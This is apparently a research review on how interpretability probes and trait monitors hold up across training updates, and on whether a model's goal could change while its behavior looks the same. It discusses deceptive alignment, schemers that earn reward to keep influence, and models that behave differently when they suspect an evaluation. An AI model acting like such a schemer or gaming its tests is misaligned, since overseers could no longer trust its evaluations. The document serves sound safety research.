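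Tsatsos's and Duan's results agree more than they seem to. Duan's probe for requests a model should refuse used the same collection of prompts as Tsatsos's, and it was also the most stable of Duan's four probes. The choice of layer may matter too, because Tsatsos picked the layer that worked best for each probe, while Duan averaged over six fixed layers.

On a second collection of prompts, the old probes' AUROC changed by between −0.015 and +0.042 on the same successors. But at the fixed threshold, they flagged 38% to 68% of harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, compared with 29% to 42% on the base models. The probes still ranked the prompts about as well as before, but their scores had shifted, much as in the example with *c* = (3, 0).

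Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026) ran the longest test in *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*. Their probe predicts whether a model still in pretraining will answer a given question correctly. A probe trained on OLMo3-7B at step 200,000 had an AUROC of 0.764 on that checkpoint and 0.751 on the last one, more than a million steps later. In between, the AUROC ranged from 0.735 to 0.763. The AUROC of a similar probe for Apertus-8B fell from 0.781 at step 400,000 to 0.743 at step 2,627,000.

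This probe lasted for a million steps, whereas Dingeto's were near chance after 1,500. The studies differ in too many ways to isolate one cause, but several of the differences probably matter.

Dingeto's probes are linear and read a single layer, whereas the durable probe is a small transformer that reads every layer, so it can still find information that moves to another layer or is encoded differently at some layers. The same study included a linear baseline, but its average AUROC was only 0.58 even on the checkpoint it was trained on, which left little signal whose decay could be measured. Another design, which adds trained adjustments to the model's own weights, fell from 0.674 to 0.568 between step 200,000 and the last checkpoint, so some probes last and others don't even on the same model and task.

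The property may also be easier to track. Hard questions tend to stay hard as a model improves, so a probe could do well by recognizing difficult questions. The small transformer also receives the model's representation of each word in the question, which would help it recognize them. In one experiment that fits this explanation, Liu and colleagues added random noise to the model's weights, and the model's average score fell from 50% to 29%. The probe still distinguished harder questions from easier ones, with its AUROC falling only from 0.789 to 0.760, but it predicted an average score of 46%, greatly underestimating how much worse the model had become.

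A probe's AUROC can also stay steady despite some decay. At step 1,400,000, the probe from step 200,000 scored 0.741, while a fresh probe trained at that checkpoint scored 0.771. This small decline is visible only when the two probes are compared.

Model size and stage of training could also matter. The story networks were tiny, whereas much of the encoding in a language model with 7 billion parameters may already have stabilized by step 200,000. Testing this would require running Dingeto's linear probes on the OLMo checkpoints. Neither study tested a probe for a goal.

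Researchers can also build probes that are less sensitive to drift. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, describe each activation by its angles to the activations of several hundred fixed examples, called anchors. If the whole activation space rotates, these angles stay the same because all the activations rotate together. After an update, researchers only have to run the anchors through the new model, without using labels or refitting the probe.

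These probes held up better than standard ones after model updates. When the researchers moved them to entirely different models, they kept on average at least 85% of their above-chance AUROC. Results varied by task, though, and on one set of questions about common misconceptions, AUROC fell from 0.89 on the original model to 0.73 on others. Bakker and Louizos also found that a transferred probe could fail even when a probe trained on the new model could easily detect the property. Some kinds of drift, such as a shift or an uneven stretch, change angles, and Dingeto found that rotation explained only about half of the loss.

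Sparse autoencoders also have a mixed record. Kissane and colleagues, cited by Tsatsos, used an autoencoder trained on a base model to reconstruct the activations of its chat version. With Mistral-7B, this preserved 98.85% of the chat model's performance at predicting text, compared with 99.01% for a newly trained autoencoder, but it worked poorly on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. Galichin and colleagues found that features from base models were still relevant in chat models but became active in different patterns. A feature that helped uncover a hidden objective at one checkpoint may therefore mean something slightly different at the next, even if the autoencoder still reconstructs the activations well.

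Drift can also result from how people use a detector. If training rewards a low score on a fixed probe, the score can fall while the unwanted behavior remains, as *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports.

### Following traits during fine-tuning

Most of these studies treat movement of the activations as a problem for the detector, but Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) used it as the signal for a trait monitor in *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*. They tried to detect emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow task, such as giving bad medical advice, makes it behave badly on unrelated questions.

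They started with seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (accepting correction), sycophancy and confidence. For each trait, they gave the original model instructions to show it and instructions to do the opposite. The difference between the average activations, scaled to length 1, became the trait direction *d*. These directions then stayed fixed. At each checkpoint, the researchers ran 115 neutral prompts through the model and measured how far the average activation had moved along each direction:

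change in trait = (average activation now − average activation at the start) · *d*

A statistical model then used the seven changes to predict what share of the language model's answers to unrelated questions would be misaligned. The researchers fitted it to training runs on four datasets and set it to raise an alarm when the predicted share exceeded 6%. They tested it on 468 checkpoints from runs on three other datasets, using four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. It missed 1.8% of the dangerous checkpoints and raised false alarms on 2.0% of the safe ones. In 20 of the 24 dangerous runs, the alarm came no later than the change in behavior.

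A trait monitor can work even if its directions no longer mean quite what they did at the start, as long as dangerous runs move the activations in similar ways. However, it does not measure the model's traits directly, and its alarms are reliable only for training similar to the runs used to calibrate it. In two of the models, ordinary math training moved the activations in nearly the same direction as training on harmful medical advice, though less far. In two Llama runs, the activations moved equally far along the main direction of change, but 4% of the answers were misaligned in one run and 29% in the other. All seven measurements were needed to tell the runs apart. When the researchers updated all the weights instead of a small added set, the distance reached its maximum by step 10, so it no longer showed how far the misalignment had progressed. Nghiem and colleagues conclude that the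 monitor may need recalibration when the training setup changes.

A model's activations can also keep changing while its behavior returns toward normal. Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, fine-tuned four chat models on math and programming and measured 15 aspects of their behavior, including sycophancy and refusal of harmful requests. Some aspects got worse early and then partly recovered, but the activations moved further from their starting point throughout. Still, larger changes along trait directions tended to accompany larger changes in behavior, with correlations of up to 0.95 in absolute value.

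The training method also mattered. Fine-tuning on example answers changed the behavioral measures by an average of 5.0 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers. Because Elcock and colleagues observed partial recoveries, distance from the starting checkpoint is better used as a reason to examine the model more closely than as a measure of what it is now pursuing.

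### Checking a detector during a training run

The different failures call for several checks, because a detector that passes one can still fail another. Before training continues, researchers should save the original model and a fixed set of prompts, including labeled examples that they don't use to fit any probe. At later checkpoints, they can then do the following:

1. **Refit.** Train a new probe at the same layer and compare it with the old one on the same held-out examples. If the new probe does clearly better, the encoding has changed. The comparison should include false alarms and misses at the threshold in use, since AUROC can't detect a shift. Refitting would miss properties for which nobody has reliable labels, and labels for a hidden goal are hard to get. It also can't show whether the model still uses the information.
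2. **Realign.** Fit a map from new to old activations on one set of prompts and test the old probe on another. Maps fitted to mismatched pairs give a baseline. If realignment works as well as refitting, the change was probably a simple drift in the encoding. It would miss a goal that has disappeared, because the map can put the old reading back, and it may fail on prompts unlike those used to fit it.
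3. **Ablate.** Remove what the detector reads, at both the old and the new checkpoint, and measure the effect on behavior. If removal used to change the behavior and no longer does, the model may now rely on something else. Backup components can give the same result, however, as the first-layer heads of Pythia-1B did for a time. Ablation also shows only whether the part matters on the prompts tested, not whether a second mechanism exists.
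4. **Compare with a fresh detector.** Search all layers and components again without assuming that the old location is right. If the new detector finds the property somewhere else, run it on the old checkpoint too, because both locations may have carried the information from the start. A search would still miss any goal that the researchers did not think to look for or that their examples never trigger.

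Duan's results suggest doing these checks after any fine-tuning, but only spot checks after quantization. To help decide which probes to check first, Duan used a statistical model to rank them by risk. The model used only information available before the update, such as the type of update and how clearly the probe separated its training examples. When 30% of cases were checked, choosing the ones ranked riskiest found up to 38 percentage points more of the failures than simpler methods did.

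Duan recommends realignment as the first repair because it requires few resources and no labels. That makes sense for detectors of prompt properties. For goal detectors, refitting and ablation should come before trusting a realigned probe, since realignment can make a detector appear to work when the network no longer has the goal it was built to detect. Tensor similarity could help decide when to run these checks, but it doesn't apply to most current models.

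The routine can show that a detector has stopped working, but there is less evidence that internal measurements can warn of a change in advance. Barez and colleagues found that nearly all demonstrations of such warnings are retrospective. The measures, like excluded loss, usually come from analyzing the finished mechanism. The trait monitor comes closer to a real forecast because Nghiem and colleagues tested it on datasets they did not use to build it. But they knew which kind of failure to look for, and they had calibrated the alarm by measuring the behavior at many checkpoints of earlier runs. Barez and colleagues argue that early-warning signals should not be considered reliable until they have been validated in a prospective test, where researchers fix the detector and its threshold beforehand and record its predictions before observing the outcome.

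## Whether a goal could be replaced without a visible change in behavior

Nobody has shown a trained model exchanging one goal for another while its behavior stayed the same. The reason to think it could happen is an argument in four steps:

1. Training scores a model only on its outputs for the training inputs.
2. More than one goal can lead to those outputs.
3. Some pressure other than the score, such as weight decay, favors one of these goals.
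4. Training can therefore move the model from one goal to the other while the score stays flat.

A goal here is an outcome that a model's actions tend to bring about across many situations, including ones that were not in training. Grokking shows that a network can replace stored answers with rules while its behavior on the training data stays the same. The evidence that goals can be replaced in this way is much patchier, and a simple video game shows what is missing.

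### The coin and the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents to play CoinRun, a game in which the player runs and jumps past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. They used reinforcement learning, which strengthens actions that lead to reward. The only reward was 10 points for touching the coin, which also ended the level. The agent started on the left, and in the training levels the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall.

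The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agents still got past the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and went to the right-hand end. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, because the agent keeps its skills in the new setting but pursues something other than the reward.

An agent that ignores the coin still runs into it fairly often. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The 3.63-point gap might only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava. It would take about 1,500 levels per agent to be fairly confident that a gap of this size isn't chance.

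These experiments compared finished agents, so they don't show whether any agent sought the coin earlier in training. The following example of a goal being replaced is hypothetical. Suppose an agent's preference for moving right is the sum of a pull toward the coin of strength *c* and a pull toward the right-hand end of strength *e*. In training levels both pull right, so the preference is *c* + *e*. When the coin is behind the agent, they pull in opposite directions and the preference is *e* − *c*. Suppose also that the weight decay penalty is 3*c*² + *e*², because recognizing a coin takes more weight than heading for the end.

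| Stage of the imagined swap | *c* | *e* | Weight penalty | Preference for right in training levels | Preference for right with the coin behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 0 | 48 | 4 | −4 |
| Midway | 2 | 2 | 16 | 4 | 0 |
| End | 1 | 3 | 12 | 4 | 2 |

The agent plays the training levels in exactly the same way throughout, while the weight penalty keeps falling. At the start it would turn back for a coin behind it, but by the end it would walk away. The swap is only partial, because reaching *c* = 0 would raise the penalty to 16, but it still reverses how the agent responds to a coin behind it.

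What would a coin probe read? Say that researchers fitted a linear probe to the agent's activations before the swap, to report where the coin is. Afterward there are three possibilities:

- **The probe still finds the coin.** The network may go on representing the coin after it has mostly stopped steering by it. The reading is then correct and misleading. Ablating what the probe reads would expose the change, because it would affect the agent's route much less than before.
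- **The reading fades.** This happens if weight decay also shrinks the weights that recognize the coin. The researchers would at least have a reason to look further.
- **The probe was reading the wall all along.** In training levels the coin is always beside the wall, so a probe fitted on those levels can do perfectly by locating the wall. It would report a coin at the right-hand end both before and after the swap.

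The last possibility is plausible. Langosco and colleagues looked at the critic, a component that estimates future reward and guides the training of the part that acts. Across 950 images, its estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them.

Moving the coin reveals the swap in all three cases. A skilled agent would get nearly every coin it could reach before the swap, but afterward its success rate would fall toward the 55% to 60% that an agent gets by running into coins on its way. Researchers would have to fit and test the probe on moved coins too.

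Moving the coin during training can stop the agent from learning the wrong goal. Goal generalization improved greatly when Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), another replication, found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for the agent to seek them anywhere. In the 2% case, if an agent heading for the right-hand end misses 44.5% of moved coins, it loses the reward in only 0.9% of all levels, and its average reward falls from 10 to about 9.91. Few people watching a training curve would notice this difference, but it was apparently enough to guide training.

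Researchers could look for a real swap in CoinRun. They could train an agent with randomly placed coins until it reliably seeks them, then continue training with the coin always at the end of the level, running the moved-coin test at every checkpoint. This would be equivalent to ungrokking, where removing examples made a network abandon a rule it had already learned.

### Goals that training can't tell apart

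Training is normally designed to score only a model's outputs. In CoinRun, an agent earns 10 points for touching the coin, whatever computation led it there. Developers could also score a model's internals, but few methods for doing so are likely to remain reliable once training optimizes against them.

The best-supported part of the argument is that several goals can fit the same training. In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, an agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, which left open whether color or shape mattered. When the researchers then offered it a red line and a yellow gem, it went for the gem 89% of the time.

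Langosco and colleagues also state the problem as a formula. The probability that an agent has goal *R*, given its behavior *τ*, is proportional to

*p*(*τ* | *R*) × *p*(*R*)

where *p*(*R*) is how plausible the goal was beforehand and *p*(*τ* | *R*) is how likely the goal makes the behavior. If seeking the coin and moving right make the training behavior equally likely, watching it can't shift the odds between them. Someone who starts out thinking one goal three times as likely as the other will still think so after a million levels.

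Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, found the same ambiguity in image classifiers. They added a small box to photographs from ten classes, such as planes and cats, and let its position depend on the class. A network could then classify a photograph by the object or by the box. They trained networks on data in which 60% of the images had the box, then fine-tuned them on 2,500 images without it. The table compares ordinary fine-tuning with a method that the researchers designed to make the network ignore the box:

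| Test images | Accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning | Accuracy after the special method |
|---|---|---|
| No box | 75.7% | 74.1% |
| Box in the right place | 98.4% | 71.5% |
| Box in a random place | 23.6% | 73.4% |
| Box in the right place, different object | 83.4% | 8.75% |

The two networks look almost the same on images without a box. Changing the box or the object, which corresponds to moving the coin, shows that one network relies on the box and the other on the object. Lubana and colleagues define a network's mechanism by which changes to the input don't affect its performance. In the terms used for grokking, the two networks therefore differ in function on altered inputs. The definition doesn't specify where in the network the computation happens.

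The worry about hidden goals in AI predates these experiments. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, introduced the term mesa-optimization for the case where a trained model is itself an optimizer. The model's own objective may be only a proxy for the one used in training, so that the two match on the training data but differ elsewhere. They use the term deceptive alignment for the case where the model has learned what the training objective is and pursues it only as a means to something else.

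An unseen swap may be much harder to detect in a deceptively aligned agent than in one that has learned a proxy goal. A proxy coincides with the intended goal because of how someone built the training levels, so new levels can separate the two. A deceptively aligned agent would fetch the coin, wherever it was, in any level the agent believed was part of training, so moving the coin might reveal nothing. The CoinRun agents are much too simple to deceive in this way, and Langosco and colleagues say that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimization.

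Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, apply similar reasoning to language models trained by reinforcement learning. They treat a motivation as a pattern inside the model that favors actions it expects to lead to a certain result. Training strengthens a motivation when the actions it favors earn reward. In a simplified model of training, they find three kinds of motivation that could all earn the maximum:

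- **Fitness-seekers** aim at reward itself, or at something closely tied to being selected by training.
- **Schemers** aim at something that they can only get later, such as long-term power, and earn reward in order to keep their influence until then.
- **Kludges** are collections of narrower drives, such as passing test cases and pleasing the user, that together produce high reward.

A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026), adds that very similar or identical behavior in training can lead to radically different outcomes once an AI is in use. It also says that the behavioral selection model leaves out the effect of an AI reflecting on its own motivations, which might be the main influence on them.

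### A pressure and a path

If reward doesn't decide between these motivations, something else has to. Langosco and colleagues expect proxies to win when they rely on simpler features than the intended goal or give more frequent feedback. Mallen and Shlegeris list several influences, and these don't all point the same way:

| Influence | Reason | What it favors |
|---|---|---|
| Simplicity | One general motivation may take fewer parameters than many narrow ones | Fitness-seeking and scheming |
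| Number of possible goals | A great many long-term goals all lead to scheming | Scheming over fitness-seeking |
| Speed | Working out why reward is useful takes extra reasoning | Fitness-seeking over scheming, and kludges over both |
| Pretraining | Models stay close to what they learned by imitation | Whatever the pretrained model already did |
| Disuse | A schemer in training may never need to do anything except earn reward | Reward-seeking in place of scheming |

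The last influence is the closest equivalent to the cleanup phase of grokking. A schemer needs some circuitry for recognizing when to stop pursuing reward. If that occasion never arises in training, removing the circuitry doesn't reduce reward and makes the model simpler. The schemer would become a reward-seeker and go on behaving as before. This change would remove the kind of motivation that Mallen and Shlegeris describe as often considered the scariest, so there is no general reason to expect an unseen replacement to produce a worse goal.

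The weakest part of the argument is that nobody has measured how strong any of these influences is. Researchers could compare the weight that the two circuits needed in modular addition, but they have no such figure for two goals in a language model. As with grokking, the favored goal would also have to take longer to develop than the other.

Even if such a pressure exists, training also needs a path from one goal to the other that doesn't lower the score. In CoinRun I made this easy by adding the two parts together. For real networks, Lubana and colleagues prove that if the network is large enough, a continuous path of low loss connects any two solutions, even when they rely on entirely different features of the input. They also found simple curves of low loss between networks that used the box and networks that ignored it, though the straight lines between the same networks passed through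 regions of high loss.

But the researchers had to search for those curves, and training need not follow them. After they fine-tuned the ordinary network on 2,500 images without a box, it still classified images by the box whenever one was present. Relying on the box did no harm on the new images, so training put little pressure on the network to stop. Fine-tuning with a large learning rate did change the mechanism, but it risked damaging useful features too. A goal that does no harm in training may therefore persist for a long time unless the pressure to replace it is strong.

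### Objections

A philosophical objection is that a swap that changes no output on any input may not change the goal. I think this is right for goals as defined here, and Mallen and Shlegeris would presumably agree, since they use motivations to describe a model's input-output behavior and make no claim about a "motivation"-shaped mechanism inside. If two circuits both send the agent to the coin in every possible level, both are coin-seeking circuits. The worry is that a swap could leave behavior the same on the inputs someone checks but change it on others, such as levels where the coin has moved. Even a swap that changes no outputs now could matter later if training continues, because circuits with the same outputs can learn new tasks at different speeds.

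Another objection is that large models rarely reach the near-zero loss at which small networks grok. In the later review of Nanda and Lieberum's write-up, Nanda also warns against treating grokking as a key to how language models learn. This weakens the analogy, but a swap is still possible, because it requires only that the two goals earn the same score, even an imperfect one. Suppose the imagined CoinRun agent still dies in lava in a tenth of its levels. It has plenty left to learn about lava, but none of that need affect the balance between the coin and the right-hand end. The swap would then happen while the score was rising, which is arguably worse for anyone monitoring the agent, since a rising score looks like a sign that training is going well.

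The objection is stronger when it concerns how long training lasts. Mallen and Shlegeris expect that even dangerously capable models won't have fully optimized behavior, and they note that current models still seem to be shaped heavily by pretraining, even after reinforcement learning. If training stops long before a weak pressure has had its effect, the original goal remains.

Reinforcement learning raises a different problem for the argument, because the data depend on what the model does. A model whose goal has begun to shift may act differently, reach new situations and get different rewards there, so the score might not stay flat. The strength of this objection depends on whether the new situations separate the two goals. In CoinRun they can't, because the level generator decides where the coin goes and touching the coin ends the level, so the agent never finds out what comes after it.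 Changing data can also hide a difference between goals. In an example from Mallen and Shlegeris, a model is caught and penalized early on for one way of cheating, and then never tries a subtler version that would have been rewarded. The objection is therefore much weaker when the same coincidence holds throughout training than when the tasks vary.

A goal might not be located in a single circuit. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall at the end of a CoinRun level permeable, the agent walked through it all 114 times it got there, although the critic's value estimates were highest just before the wall. One training run had thus produced a policy that acted as if the goal were to move right and a critic that assigned high value to being at the wall, and neither tracked the coin. In the maze-solving network, the 11 channels that Mini and colleagues identified were also only part of what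 led the agent to the cheese.

Language models may be somewhat more consistent in the mechanisms they learn. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) examined three models fine-tuned on bad medical, financial and sports advice, respectively. On 168 prompts outside those subjects, they gave misaligned answers 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the time. At three shared locations, activations from one model could partly replace those from another, which suggests that the three models share only part of the mechanism.

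If goals are spread out like this, one complete goal is unlikely to replace another in a single step. It seems more likely that some drives would gradually gain influence while others lost it. That change would be no easier to see, because a narrow drive can survive training if it coincides with reward in just a few situations, and a detector attached to one circuit would miss most of the change.

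### Which moved first in emergent misalignment

The nearest real cases come from emergent misalignment, in which narrow training leads to bad behavior on unrelated questions. The behavior visibly changes, so these are not cases of a goal changing under constant behavior. But as Nghiem and colleagues point out, ordinary training signals such as loss largely fail to reflect the change. Someone who looked only at the training curve would miss it, so it is useful to know whether the internals change before the behavior does.

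In 2025, Turner and colleagues reported a sharp internal shift in models they fine-tuned with a very small adapter, a set of added weights that can change the model's activations along only one direction. According to *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026), the models learned the directions for misalignment within a narrow window of training steps, and the transition appeared in both the fine-tuned weights and how misalignment responded to scaling. These results link the internal change to behavior but do not show that it came first. The same theoretical paper does predict that the behavioral transition comes after the size of the gradient peaks, but it leaves this to be tested.

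Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, tried to find the shift again. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. To detect sudden turns in the adapter's weights, they measured the angle at each point between the direction to the weights five steps earlier and the direction to the weights five steps later. The cosine of this angle is −1 for a straight path, 0 for a right-angled turn and 1 for a complete reversal.

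The cosine jumped at around step 200 of the first phase but not in the later phases, even though the switch to safe advice also changed the model's behavior. Rao and colleagues conclude that such internal signatures don't consistently accompany misalignment. They also measured behavior at far fewer checkpoints than they did the weights, so it would have been hard to tell if one changed shortly before the other.

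Their behavioral results were also fragile, because they depended on the length of the answers. In the first experiments, 40 examples of safe advice seemed to be enough to realign the model, which then resisted further training on risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid realignment largely disappeared and they could misalign the model again. It is hard to say which of two changes came first when one of them depends on something so superficial.

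*Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* (2026) provides slightly better evidence that internal changes can precede behavioral ones. Persistent homology describes the shape of a cloud of points, here a model's activations, by features such as clusters and loops that remain visible across a range of scales. During fine-tuning of TinyLlama, Gemma and Mistral models, this shape changed substantially while the refusal rate on harmful prompts stayed at the noise level of about 2% to 3%, so a test of refusals alone would have shown no change in behavior.

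A finer measure, the change in next-token probabilities between checkpoints, showed that the outputs were changing too. The shape of the activations changed fastest at the same time as the outputs or, in several cases, slightly earlier. The internals may therefore have changed slightly before the outputs, but much of the apparent gap between changing internals and flat behavior came from a coarse test. It is similarly unclear whether the trait monitor of Nghiem and colleagues gives advance warning, since alarms "at or before" the change in behavior include those that came at the same time.

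These studies mostly report correlations, but *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) adds an intervention. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on part of GPT-4o's pretraining data and used it to compare the model's activations before and after fine-tuning on incorrect advice. They then suppressed the misalignment by steering the activations away from features that had become more active.

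The autoencoder had learned its features from pretraining data, and it could still identify the relevant ones after fine-tuning. This suggests that fine-tuning had largely strengthened something the model could already represent. If goals usually change this way, the changes may be easier to detect than grokking suggests, because a feature that researchers already know about becomes more active. Researchers would still have to know which feature to watch.

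### When a model recognizes the test

Exposing a swap through behavior always requires a situation in which the two goals lead to different actions. For language models, Mallen and Shlegeris describe "honest tests", in which developers credibly offer a model high reward for doing something harmful. A reward-seeker accepts the offer. A model with the intended goals declines it, and so does a model that cares about its later influence, because accepting would reveal its goals. Barez and colleagues also argue that safety measures based on behavior are not robust to deceptive alignment.

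Such a model has to recognize when it is being tested, and current models often suspect that they are. The UK AI Security Institute (2026) reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The institute also finds that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

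A model can consider that a situation might be a test without acting differently because of it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how Anthropic used tools that read the model's internals to look for cases where it did act differently for this reason. In 43% of audit transcripts, a judge linked signs that Mythos 5.2 was treating the situation as a test to a concrete choice the model made. The figure for Claude Opus 5.5 was 36%.

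As a rough illustration, suppose a model's goal has changed, and the new goal would show in half of the tests that the model doesn't recognize. If it recognizes no tests, its chance of passing ten is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%, so ten passes would be strong evidence against a swap. Now suppose the model suspects it is being tested in 96% of tests and behaves well in all of those. The new goal would then show in only 2% of tests, and the chance of passing all ten would be 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, so ten passes would be very weak evidence against a swap.

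This is a worst case, and nothing suggests that Mythos 5.2 hides a goal whenever it suspects a test. To find out how far real models are from this case, developers would have to measure how much a model's behavior changes, and in which direction, as it grows more suspicious that it is being tested. According to cheema, the system card for Mythos 5.2 gives little or no estimate of either.
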